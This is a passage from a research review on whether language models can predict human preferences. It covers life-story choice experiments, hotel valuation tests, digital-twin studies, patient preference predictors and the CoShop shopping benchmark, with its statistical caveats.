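(1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.09) × 0.59 = 0.38

The actual correlation was 0.326, which is 86% of the unrounded maximum of 0.378. The researchers call this percentage the majority-following rate. For reasoned choices, the rate is 92%.

The calculation assumes that GPT-5.4 picks one of the two lives at random on the other 14% of pairs, where it fails to identify the majority's preference. Half of those picks would match the majority's preference by chance. Apart from its occasional careless answers, GPT-5.4 would therefore agree with the majority on 93% of pairs, or 96% with reasoning.

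These figures could also be too high because the calculation assumes that failures are equally likely on lopsided and close pairs. If GPT-5.4 mostly fails on close pairs, which seems likely, each failure barely lowers the correlation, so there must be more failures than the calculation implies. Assuming the same lead for every pair, rather than a beta distribution, would lower the majority-following rate estimated from the same four correlations from 86% to 77%. Sampling error alone leaves a range from about 63% to the maximum of 100%. So the data support the claim that GPT-5.4 usually sides with the majority, but not a precise rate.

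### What a longer life is worth

A model could pick the more popular life most of the time and still misjudge how much people would give up to live longer. To compare these trade-offs, the researchers estimated how much each difference between two stories changed the chance of choosing one of them, then divided each effect by the effect of income. Suppose that living 1% longer influences people's choices as much as earning 3% more. People's valuation of longevity is then 3, and a model with a valuation of 4.3 overstates it by about 43%. Random answers weaken all the effects in the same proportion, so they don't change this ratio.

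The researchers did the same for the 28 templates. A template's valuation covers everything fixed in it, such as the marriage, the career and the manner of death. A valuation of 0.5 means that these things are worth as much as an income about 65% higher. When the researchers plotted GPT-5.4's valuations against people's, the slope was 1.00 for direct choices and 1.28 for reasoned ones. A slope of 1 means that a difference between two lives counts for as much in the model's choices as in people's. People's valuations explained 84% of the variation in the model's valuations for direct choices and 58% for reasoned ones. The slope of exactly 1.00 for direct choices is partly luck, since its margin of error is about 0.4 either way.

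Of the five randomised attributes, only income, longevity and hardship at work affected people's choices clearly enough for a comparison. The table shows how far each model's valuations were from people's. The last column gives the effect of showing a story first, as a multiple of the same effect in people. A negative number means the model's effect went in the opposite direction to people's.

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Longevity | Hardship at work | Order effect |
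|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | −32% | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | +126% | +75% | 1.7 |
| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% | 0.4 |
| o4-mini | 0.30 | +21% | +65% | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% | 3.5 |

Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that the valuations from GPT-5.4's direct choices are within 50% of people's and that the differences are not statistically significant. This is a generous standard, because the experiment could not have detected a fairly large mistake. The margin of error for longevity runs from slightly below people's valuation to nearly double it.

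Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at these trade-offs. It responded less to income and more to longevity than when it chose without reasoning, and it valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, while weighing income against years of life depends more on intuition.

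The variation between models is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to replace a survey with a model. GPT-4o predicted choices less well than GPT-5.4 but came closest to people's valuation of longevity. Without the human data, an analyst could not tell whether to rely on GPT-4o mini, which undervalued a longer life by 72%, or GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which overvalued it by 126%.

The order effects are also large. The researchers randomised the order of the stories, which let them correct for these effects on average, but an assistant cannot rely on randomisation when it makes one decision for one user. In a preliminary test on 2,500 pairs, the researchers showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders. Swapping the stories changed the probability it gave to a story by about 11 percentage points on average when its confidence was at least 80%, and by about 28 points when its confidence was below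 60%. An assistant should therefore query the model with both orders and treat a change of answer as a sign that the options are close.

### Adding facts about the person

The researchers estimate that someone who always named the majority's preference would match about 71% of people's answers, while someone who knew each person's own preference would match about 85%. Facts about the respondent should help close that gap.

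The researchers queried GPT-5.4 again with each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. The correlation rose by only 0.004 for both direct and reasoned choices. They then added the person's ratings on eight attitudes, including how important a long life was to them and how willing they were to work extra for more pay. This raised the correlation for direct choices from 0.33 to 0.36 but lowered it for reasoned choices from 0.36 to 0.33.

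The information changed GPT-5.4's choices considerably more than simply repeating the question did, but on the whole it brought them no closer to the respondent's. Careless attitude ratings can't explain much of this, because people gave similar ratings four weeks later. Perhaps GPT-5.4 drew the wrong conclusions from the ratings, or perhaps the ratings are only weakly related to which life a person would choose. Testing how well an ordinary regression predicts choices from the same ratings would help decide between these explanations. Either way, the experiment supports claims about Americans on average, not about individuals. Predicting individual preferences is a separate problem with its own experiments.

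### An earlier test with money and waiting

Three years earlier, models had done much worse on a simpler trade-off. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in 22 languages, to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The extra delay ranged from one month to three years, and the larger reward corresponded to an annual interest rate of 5% to 200%.

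GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed with the interest rate. But when both rewards came at the same time, their size did affect its choice. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, meaning that the second criterion matters only when the options tie on the first. With such preferences, no amount of money would make up for a longer wait, so there is no trade-off to measure.

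GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate. Goli and Singh could therefore estimate its discount rate δ, which gives a reward r that arrives after d months the present value

r / (1 + δ)^(d/12)

For questions in English about dollars, GPT-4's discount rate was 119% a year, which makes a dollar received in a year worth 46 cents now. Comparable studies of people had found rates between 4% and 30%, which make that dollar worth between 77 and 96 cents. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing raised the share of choices for the later reward from 16% to 34.5%, but the estimated rate remained above 100% for many languages.

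These human discount rates had been in print for years, some for decades, and GPT-4 still didn't reproduce them. Evidently, a model's choices don't always match published estimates, even when those estimates are in its training text. This makes it somewhat less likely that GPT-5.4 did well on the life stories by recalling the literature on the value of a longer life.

GPT-4 did reproduce one difference between groups. Some languages, such as German, let speakers describe the future in the present tense, and earlier research had found that their speakers save and plan more. GPT-4's answers were also more patient in those languages, with a discount rate of about 180%, compared with about 210% in the others. Goli and Singh concluded that models were better suited to suggesting hypotheses about preferences than to measuring them. Abdel Haq and colleagues claim more for models, but they also recommend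 using them to complement human surveys, for example as a cheap pilot to find which attributes are worth randomising.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better models, because the tasks also differ. A story about a whole life resembles ordinary writing much more than an offer of 1,000 tokens does.

### Lives or descriptions of lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues call their hypothesis the revelation conjecture. Its weakest form is only that preferences estimated from a model's choices are statistically related to those estimated from people's choices. In its strongest form, the two sets of estimates are the same apart from sampling error. They contrast the conjecture with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce patterns in text without representing what people value. On that view, GPT-5.4 picks whichever story sounds more like the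 description of a good life.

The weak form doesn't conflict with this view. People tend to write warmly about lives they would like to have, so even a model that only detected warmth would make choices related to human preferences. The disagreement is about whether a model also gets the quantities right, and whether its choices depend on the facts of a life or on how someone describes it.

The randomised attributes are the best evidence for the researchers' side. Changing an age at death from 73 to 79 doesn't change a story's tone, yet GPT-5.4 responded in the same direction as people and, when it chose directly, by a roughly similar amount relative to income. The close match on the 28 templates is less informative, because a charming story could attract both people and GPT-5.4, regardless of what they thought of the life it described. The researchers, however, regard the templates as the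 more general test.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested wording more directly with hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They had language models choose one room from each of 240 pairs on behalf of a user. They used these choices to calculate willingness to pay for a feature, which is how much more a room with the feature could cost and still be as attractive as one without it. They took the human values from a 2015 study of a hotel in Hong Kong. Amounts in the table are in Hong Kong dollars per night, for rooms that cost between 1,600 and 3,200.

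| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |
| Guest smartphone | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |

Every model valued the view less than people did, and valued the club and free cancellation more. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures for comparison, not as correct answers. A model that decides for someone else may have good reason to be careful about cancellation. But they noticed that the prompt described the club at greater length than the other features, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When they removed that description, the models' valuations of the club fell by about half. When they added sentences about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, the value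 of the harbour view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models.

The descriptions also contain information, so this is weaker support for the parrot view than it looks. Guests should pay more for a club that serves breakfast, and a view with sunsets may be better. Without people's reactions to the same changes, we can't tell how much of the effect is a mistake. Still, hotels write their own descriptions, so a travel assistant that reacts this strongly would be easy to exploit.

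A fairer test is to reword every feature while keeping the facts the same. Across three paraphrases, Gemini's valuations stayed fairly stable, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that some became negative. Dependence on wording therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than an unavoidable result of learning from text.

Facts about the user had much more extreme effects than in the life-story experiment. When Gemini was told that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, it always chose the cheaper room. When it was told that an employer was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, its choices implied that access to the club was worth over HK$92,000 a night. Business travellers in the human study valued it at HK$513. The larger figure is less absurd than it looks, because a user who pays nothing has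 little reason to care about the price, and dividing by a very small effect of price gives a very large number. But few employers who say they will pay for everything would pay for club access however much it cost.

Abdel Haq and colleagues have not yet tried the paraphrase test on the life stories. They could ask several writers to retell the 28 lives without changing the facts, then check whether GPT-5.4's valuations change more than people's do.

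## Predicting one person's answers: digital twins

In the life-story experiment, GPT-5.4 received only a few facts about each person, which helped it little. To create a digital twin, researchers instead put someone's whole interview or survey history into a language model's prompt and ask the model to answer new questions as that person would. If this worked, a model could learn Ana's preferences once and predict her choices in areas nobody had asked her about.

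### Agents built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans for the first large test. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for two hours, following a script written by sociologists and adding its own follow-up questions. The script covered subjects such as the person's life story and their views on race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. For every new question, the researchers gave a language model the person's whole transcript and told it to imitate them.

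Participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. The agents picked the same answer as the person 69% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the paper's best-known result, that the agents were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. On the same scale, random guessing would score about 33%, and agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, 14 points lower than agents given the interview.

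Park and colleagues later revised *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and retitled it *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. In the revision, agents built from interviews score 83%, those built from surveys 82%, those built from both 86%, and those built from demographics alone 74%. The first version concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys, because survey-based agents scored only 76% in a smaller test. The revised figures no longer support that conclusion, and they reduce the advantage of interviews over demographics to 9 points.

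More information about a person also seems to bring diminishing returns. In the first version, deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered the score only from 85% to 79%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 83%, so the agents relied mainly on facts rather than on how people expressed themselves.

### Twins in nineteen new studies

The most demanding test so far used people from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues created for building digital twins. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) report in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* that 2,058 people each answered 500 questions, of which 88, from 17 tasks, are held out for testing. Of those 88, 48 come from experiments on biases in judgment and 40 are decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Most of the other questions measure personality, and the rest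 cover demographics, cognitive ability and economic preferences.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or to apply for a job. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to all 500 original questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The twin then answered the same new questions as the person.

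The researchers measured accuracy by how close the two answers were:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / length of the scale

If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
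|---|---|---|
| Full survey history | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins were no more accurate with the full history than with 14 demographic facts, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. The full history did improve the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. If answers are normally distributed, twins with a correlation of 0.2 put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. The best version, GPT-4.1 without random variation in its answers, had a correlation of 0.232.

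### Accuracy without individual differences

Like the match rate, this measure of accuracy can be high for a model that uses no information about individuals. Suppose people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1 are normally distributed around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their average distance from the mean is then 0.08, which is the standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.8. A model that always predicts 0.5 therefore has an accuracy of 0.92.

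Correlation can also rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose Ana rates her sense of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and Ben rates his at 4. Twins based on demographics might give 3 for both, while twins based on full histories might give 3 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Every prediction is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair of twins shows that Ben feels less in control than Ana. Peng and colleagues found nearly this pattern for one outcome, a measure of lack of control. The full history raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

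Which measure matters depends on how the predictions will be used. A charity deciding whom to ask first for a donation needs to rank people in the right order. An assistant that buys things for Ana needs to know whether she would pay a particular price, which it can't learn from a correct ranking.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five.

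The first is too little individuality. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person (a distance of 0.175 on a scale of 0 to 1) than to the person's own answers (0.252).

The second is stereotyping. Twins with the full history were even closer to twins with only demographics, at a distance of 0.132. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics and neglect the rest of their information. But two sets of answers from the same language model share its tendencies, while a person's answers contain random variation that no twin could predict, so the distances would probably follow this order even if the twins used the history well. The nearly identical accuracy is better evidence for stereotyping. However, the full history did improve the correlation,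 so the twins must have used information in it that demographics could not provide.

The third distortion is that the twins represented some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Part of this difference may come from the accuracy measure, which favours people whose answers are close to the average.

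Fourth, the twins' answers were biased on some topics. They showed more trust in other people than their human counterparts' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Yet when they rated the creativity of ideas, they marked down those that came from humans. Such errors matter even to a researcher interested only in averages, because the twins' average answer differed from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error one would expect from surveying eight to ten people.

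Peng and colleagues call the fifth distortion hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly where their human counterparts got them wrong. They also failed to reproduce some familiar biases, such as the tendency to favour the middle option of three. Twins did show a strong preference for default options in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment. Researchers who test twins only on famous experiments will therefore overestimate how well they reproduce human behaviour.

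### Predicting the average answer for everyone

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares language models with a simple baseline, which predicts that every person will give the average answer of the other participants. The paper scores both from 0 to 100 on four datasets. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation around the average answer the language model explained.

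| Dataset | Language model | Average answer | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Held-out questions of Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American political survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social-science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average of other people's answers predicted a person's answer better than the digital twin did in every comparison. The average has an advantage because it requires other people's answers to the same question, whereas a twin can answer a question that nobody has seen before. But a researcher who has those answers would get better predictions from the average than from the twin.

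The twins did contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person in the new studies with another person's twin, the variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The twins can still predict less accurately than a model with no such information, because their answers vary more than the information justifies. With a correlation of 0.23, the predictions with the smallest squared error should vary only 23% as much as people's answers do. For a typical outcome, the twins' predictions varied 63% as much. Even if their average answer were exactly right, their squared error would be about 11% larger than the error from predicting the average for everyone.

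This complicates Peng and colleagues' first distortion. The twins vary too little for simulating a population, since they leave out people with unusual views, but too much for guessing what Ana would answer. A developer can't fix both problems with the same adjustment.

### How much there is to predict

Low correlations would be nobody's fault if people's departures from the average were mostly random. Ahn and colleagues checked this with the questions that participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered twice, about four weeks apart. Suppose the average answer is 60 and Ana answers 80, a deviation of 20. Each deviation d has a stable part s and a random part e:

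d₁ = s + e₁ on the first occasion, and d₂ = s + e₂ on the second

If the random parts are independent, the correlation between d₁ and d₂ equals the share of the variation that is stable. The correlation was 0.612, so no model could explain more than about 61% of the variation in these deviations. The twins explained 5.3%, less than a tenth of that maximum.

The researchers then divided the stable part in two. A person's tendency to give higher or lower answers than others across all questions accounts for 6.4 percentage points. The other 54.8 points come from differences on particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

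The 54.8 points may reflect many dimensions of preference that each affect answers to only one question, or a few that each affect answers to many. We can't tell which from this figure alone. Suppose Ana is frugal. She will answer below the average on questions about buying things and above it on questions about saving, and these deviations cancel in her overall tendency. All of her frugality then counts as question-specific, although it is a single trait.

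The evidence suggests that twins miss this part both because the language model fails to use some relevant information in the survey history and because the history lacks some of it. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same histories, which learned from other participants' answers to each question. It explained 15.4% of the variation in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% in the new studies, against 5.3% and 4.4% for the language model. So the histories contain relevant information that the twins didn't use. But the regression fell far short of 61%, which suggests that most of what is stable about a person's answers is hard to infer from their other answers.

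Peng and colleagues reached a similar result with another standard method, gradient-boosted decision trees. Even after training on 650 people's answers to a question, the correlation between the method's predictions and new people's answers stayed below 0.29. The method needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, while the twins had seen no one's answers to the question. Twins therefore have some use for ranking people on a completely new question, since the alternative is to run a fairly large survey first.

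### Why the interview agents looked better

Most of the difference between Park and colleagues' 85% and Peng and colleagues' 0.20 probably comes from what the researchers measured and which questions they asked, rather than from the technology.

Like Park and colleagues, Twin-2K-500 divides its twins' accuracy by people's own consistency, and it reports 88%. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the twins scored 89.0% and the average answer scored 92.6%. The same twins then did poorly in Peng and colleagues' studies. Park and colleagues did not compare their agents with the most popular answer to each question, so it is unclear how close always giving that answer would come to their 85%.

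For questions with numerical answers, Park and colleagues also reported correlations much higher than 0.20, such as 0.78 for personality. But they calculated each correlation across one person's answers instead of across people. Almost everyone says that their family is important to them, and almost nobody says that they enjoy being stuck in traffic. A model that only predicts the typical answer to each question can therefore produce answers that correlate with Ana's, and it would do equally well for Ben.

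The tasks also differed. The General Social Survey asks about people's backgrounds and political and social attitudes, and a two-hour interview about someone's life will often touch on these. Peng and colleagues point out that the transcripts are not public, so other researchers can't easily check how much the interviews overlap with the test questions. The survey is also so well known that the model's training data could include a lot about it. In the 19 new studies, most questions had no obvious counterpart in the twins' histories.

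Ahn and colleagues' results show how much such a connection matters. On ten questions about participants' own support for various policies, the question-specific part that the twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of all variation around the average. On 29 other questions it accounted for only 0.4%, although people were about equally consistent on both sets. A likely explanation is that the histories recorded political ideology, which is closely related to supporting a policy but less so to some other political judgments. The political subject of the questions isn't enough to explain the difference, because Peng and colleagues found that twins did worse than usual on political outcomes.

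The form of the input probably matters least. In the revision of Park and colleagues' paper, agents built from surveys did almost exactly as well as agents built from interviews. However, those surveys included other questions from the General Social Survey, so their content was similar to the test questions.

### Selecting and structuring the history

If a long history contains only a few relevant answers, picking them out might help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tried this on the purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500, such as whether someone would buy a box of 30 fruit drinks for $9.43. A language model read the questions and proposed traits that might affect the answers. The researchers kept a trait only if adding the evidence for it improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products.

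The two traits that remained were restraint in spending, measured by four survey answers, and a taste for distinctive brands, measured by three. The final prompt kept only these seven answers from the 500-question history. It also included a rule for using them, for instance that dislike of popular brands should count only when the product is clearly a popular brand.

The researchers then tested the prompt on 30 other people and 20 other products. With the small model GPT-5.4-nano, the share of correct predictions rose from 57.3% to 62.3%. Measured against the answers the same people gave later, it rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. Larger models that read the full history did no better than the small model with seven answers. When asked twice, people gave the same answer 85% of the time.

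The method also lets a developer see which answers supported a prediction. But a further test raises doubts about what the improvement means. Deng and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on the same seven answers and features of each product. It got 65.8% right, more than the language model did. When they randomly swapped the seven answers between people, the tree's predictions did not change, because it had learned only which products people in general tend to buy.

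A second tree, which used a summary score for each trait, reached 68.5%, but this fell to 65.2% when the researchers swapped the scores between people. The information the two traits contain about individuals therefore added about 3 points. The researchers did not report a swapping test for the language model, so its gain of 5 to 7 points may reflect better predictions about each person or about what people buy in general.

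Ye and colleagues reorganised the whole history instead of selecting from it. A language model turned each person's answers into a profile with three parts: who the person is and what they believe, how they make decisions, and what they value. For 100 people, using these profiles instead of the raw history raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with one small model and 1.19 with another. Nearly all of the gain came from the part about values, and it was concentrated in the purchase decisions, which made up a third of the scored answers but only one of the 17 tasks. When every task counted equally, the gain remained significant for only one of the two models.

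One version of the prompt told the language model to "infer aggressively" about people from every available signal, including somatic symptoms and contradictions between what they said and how they chose. The resulting profiles were about as good as those that only restated what people had said.

### Training on people's answers

Developers can also train a model on people's answers instead of putting them in the prompt. With panel data, in which the same people take part in several studies over time, a model might learn how earlier answers relate to later ones. So far, such training has made twins more varied but not more faithful. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But according to Ahn and colleagues' analysis, the question-specific part it recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of the variation.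 The typical error in its estimates of the average answers also rose, from 9 to 20 points out of 100.

A model called Socrates, trained on 170 social-science experiments, shows one reason for this. One version explained 7.6% of the variation around the average in the experiments it had learned from, but 0.7% in 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.8% in the new ones. Socrates learned about the particular questions in its training, and little of that carried over to new experiments.

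Digital twins can also be built from a person's own writing instead of questionnaires. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's social-media posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The models' predictions were not consistently better with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not systematically help. Predictions were best for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For very high or low scorers, the predictions often stayed near the middle, or were good at one end of the scale and bad at the other.

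Most people score near the middle, so such a model can have a low average error while failing for the people whose personality is most distinctive. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting errors separately for low, middle and high scorers. Their models are now old, and social-media posts may reveal little about some traits. But when the researchers told GPT-4 the person's trait scores, it filled in the questionnaire fairly consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Much of its difficulty was apparently in working out what someone is like, rather than in answering as that kind of person.

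### Speaking for a patient

These weaknesses matter most when the person can't correct the twin. If a patient is unconscious, relatives usually have to guess which treatment the patient would want. Researchers have proposed that a language model trained on the patient's own statements and past decisions could help them.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project at the National University of Singapore's medical school (NUS Medicine), learns from people's answers to scenarios how they weigh a longer life against comfort, independence and not being a burden on others. It then suggests treatments in new situations, shows which values led to each suggestion and points out contradictions. NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but doesn't report how many people took part or what share would have agreed with the most common choice. People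 are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it first and are then asked whether they accept it.

In Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy from a limited sample of answers. Cheng describes this accuracy as comparable to that of human surrogates. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Predictions were better when the treatments differed more obviously, but relatives need the least help in those cases.

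Sample choices helped much less in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of decisions about which patient should receive a transplant. Giving language models 20 of a person's decisions as examples improved their predictions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted between 76% and 82% of the person's other decisions, depending on the version of the task, so the examples contained enough information about the person but the language models failed to use it. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, by contrast, Claude used 13 choices about as well as a standard economic model did. A hospital would need to test its own system on its own kind of decision to know how much sample choices help.

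It would also need to test the system on patients whose wishes differ from the majority's. A model that defaults to the usual answer will be wrong about these patients. Because it is given their words, it may also phrase that answer just as they would, which would make it hard for relatives to question.

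## People without a settled preference: the CoShop study and the case against utility functions

Researchers score a digital twin by comparing its answers with the person's own, which assumes the person has an answer. Someone buying her first hiking boots may have no view on lug depth (how deep the tread is) because she has never heard of it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (*Beyond expert users*, 2026) argue that AI agents usually treat such a person as an expert who has left something out, and so ask her questions she can't answer. They built a benchmark, CoShop, to test whether agents can help people work out what they want.

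### A shopper who starts with gaps

In their model of a user, called CoPref, Ana has a target item, such as a particular dress, and its features determine all her preferences. If the dress is cotton, she prefers cotton. At first she is aware of only a few of these preferences. The agent has to help her form the others, and the help she needs depends on the type of feature, according to a classification from economics:

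- For search features, such as price, a question is enough.
- For experience features, she has to see examples before she knows what she likes.
- For credence features, such as viscose or lyocell fabric, she needs an explanation.

The researchers checked this model with 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. So people have gaps of this kind. But everyone got the help they asked for and nobody had to answer without it, so we can't tell how much the help contributed. The researchers also counted anything a person wrote as a preference, without checking whether the person would give the same answer later.

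CoShop has 300 simulated users, 100 each for clothes, films and books. The researchers based each user on a real person's history and used the last item that person bought or rated highly as the target. A typical clothes shopper has about 37 relevant preferences and starts out aware of four. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, writes her messages but receives only the preferences she has formed so far.

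The agent has five turns, in which it can ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items. It then searches a catalogue of 27,000 to 39,000 items and recommends five. The user picks one of the five, using only the preferences she has formed, and the attempt succeeds if she picks the target. The agent can therefore fail by not recommending the target, or by not helping the user form the preferences she needs to recognise it.

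### How the agents did

The table shows how often users ended up with the target. In the first column, the agent received all the user's preferences at the start. In the second, it had to ask for them, but it could learn the user's preference on every feature by asking questions.

| Model | Clothes, all preferences given | Clothes, questions enough | Clothes, CoShop | Films, CoShop | Books, CoShop |
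|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

For clothes, the agents could find the right item once they knew what the user wanted. They lost some accuracy when they had to ask, and much more when the user needed examples or explanations. Most failures happened before the user saw the recommendations. With GPT-5.2, the target was among the five recommended items 65% of the time, and users picked it 56% of the time.

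GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said. For example, after one user asked for a T-shirt with no hood, pockets or lining, GPT-5.2 asked about all three again when the conversation turned to floral designs. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, typically used all five turns, helped users form more of their preferences, and did best on films and books.

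The agents also described their examples poorly, often repeating features the user already knew about. When the researchers substituted descriptions that covered every feature, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Access to the user's purchase or rating history did not help, and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average to 24%.

Some of the low scores come from the benchmark itself. The prompt described when explanations would be useful, but no agent volunteered one. However, the prompt also told agents to keep their messages brief, while the simulator counted an explanation only if it was at least a paragraph about a single feature. The researchers also inferred each feature's type from people's histories, which had some odd results. For example, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers, so none can name a favourite author until the agent has given an explanation.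 Success also requires the exact target, though a real shopper might be just as happy with a very similar dress. On a measure that gives credit for similarity, the agents scored between 83 and 92 out of 100 for clothes, compared with 68 for random picks from an initial search.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a later shopping benchmark, adds preferences for niche options users are unlikely to think of themselves, preferences they will compromise on, and preferences no product can satisfy. But in both benchmarks the designers decide in advance what the user will end up wanting. An agent can help Ana realize that she prefers cotton, but can't change her preference to linen. Saracay and colleagues call this constructing a preference, though it is closer to discovering one, and the psychological research they draw on makes a stronger claim.

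### Preferences that people form while answering

According to that research, people often have no stored answer to a question about what they prefer. They form one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and the question affects which considerations come to mind.

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although its two programmes had the same outcomes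 as the first group's.

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently with the other wording. Random answering can't explain this, because it pulls both percentages towards 50% and doesn't turn a majority into a minority. Critics have suggested that some people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two wordings conveyed slightly different facts.

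The order of questions can matter for a similar reason, since an earlier question can bring to mind a consideration that affects later answers. Chen and colleagues found that people's general priorities are a poor guide to which concrete features of a chatbot's answers they reward. Consistency over time is weaker evidence of a settled preference than it seems. If Ana gives the same answer to the same question a month later, the wording may have led her to it both times.

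*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this research to the comparisons used to train chatbots. It argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference, especially on complex questions about values. If so, developers need to establish whether they have collected preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) tests three ways to make people's answers fit the formulas that algorithms use to interpret them: showing people the quantities in the formula, training them to follow it, and changing the question. Each had a significant effect for at least one formula. The paper presents them as ways to collect better data without altering what people ultimately want. That makes sense if the preference already exists, but if people form it as they answer, these methods may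 change the preference researchers are trying to measure.

### What a utility function leaves out

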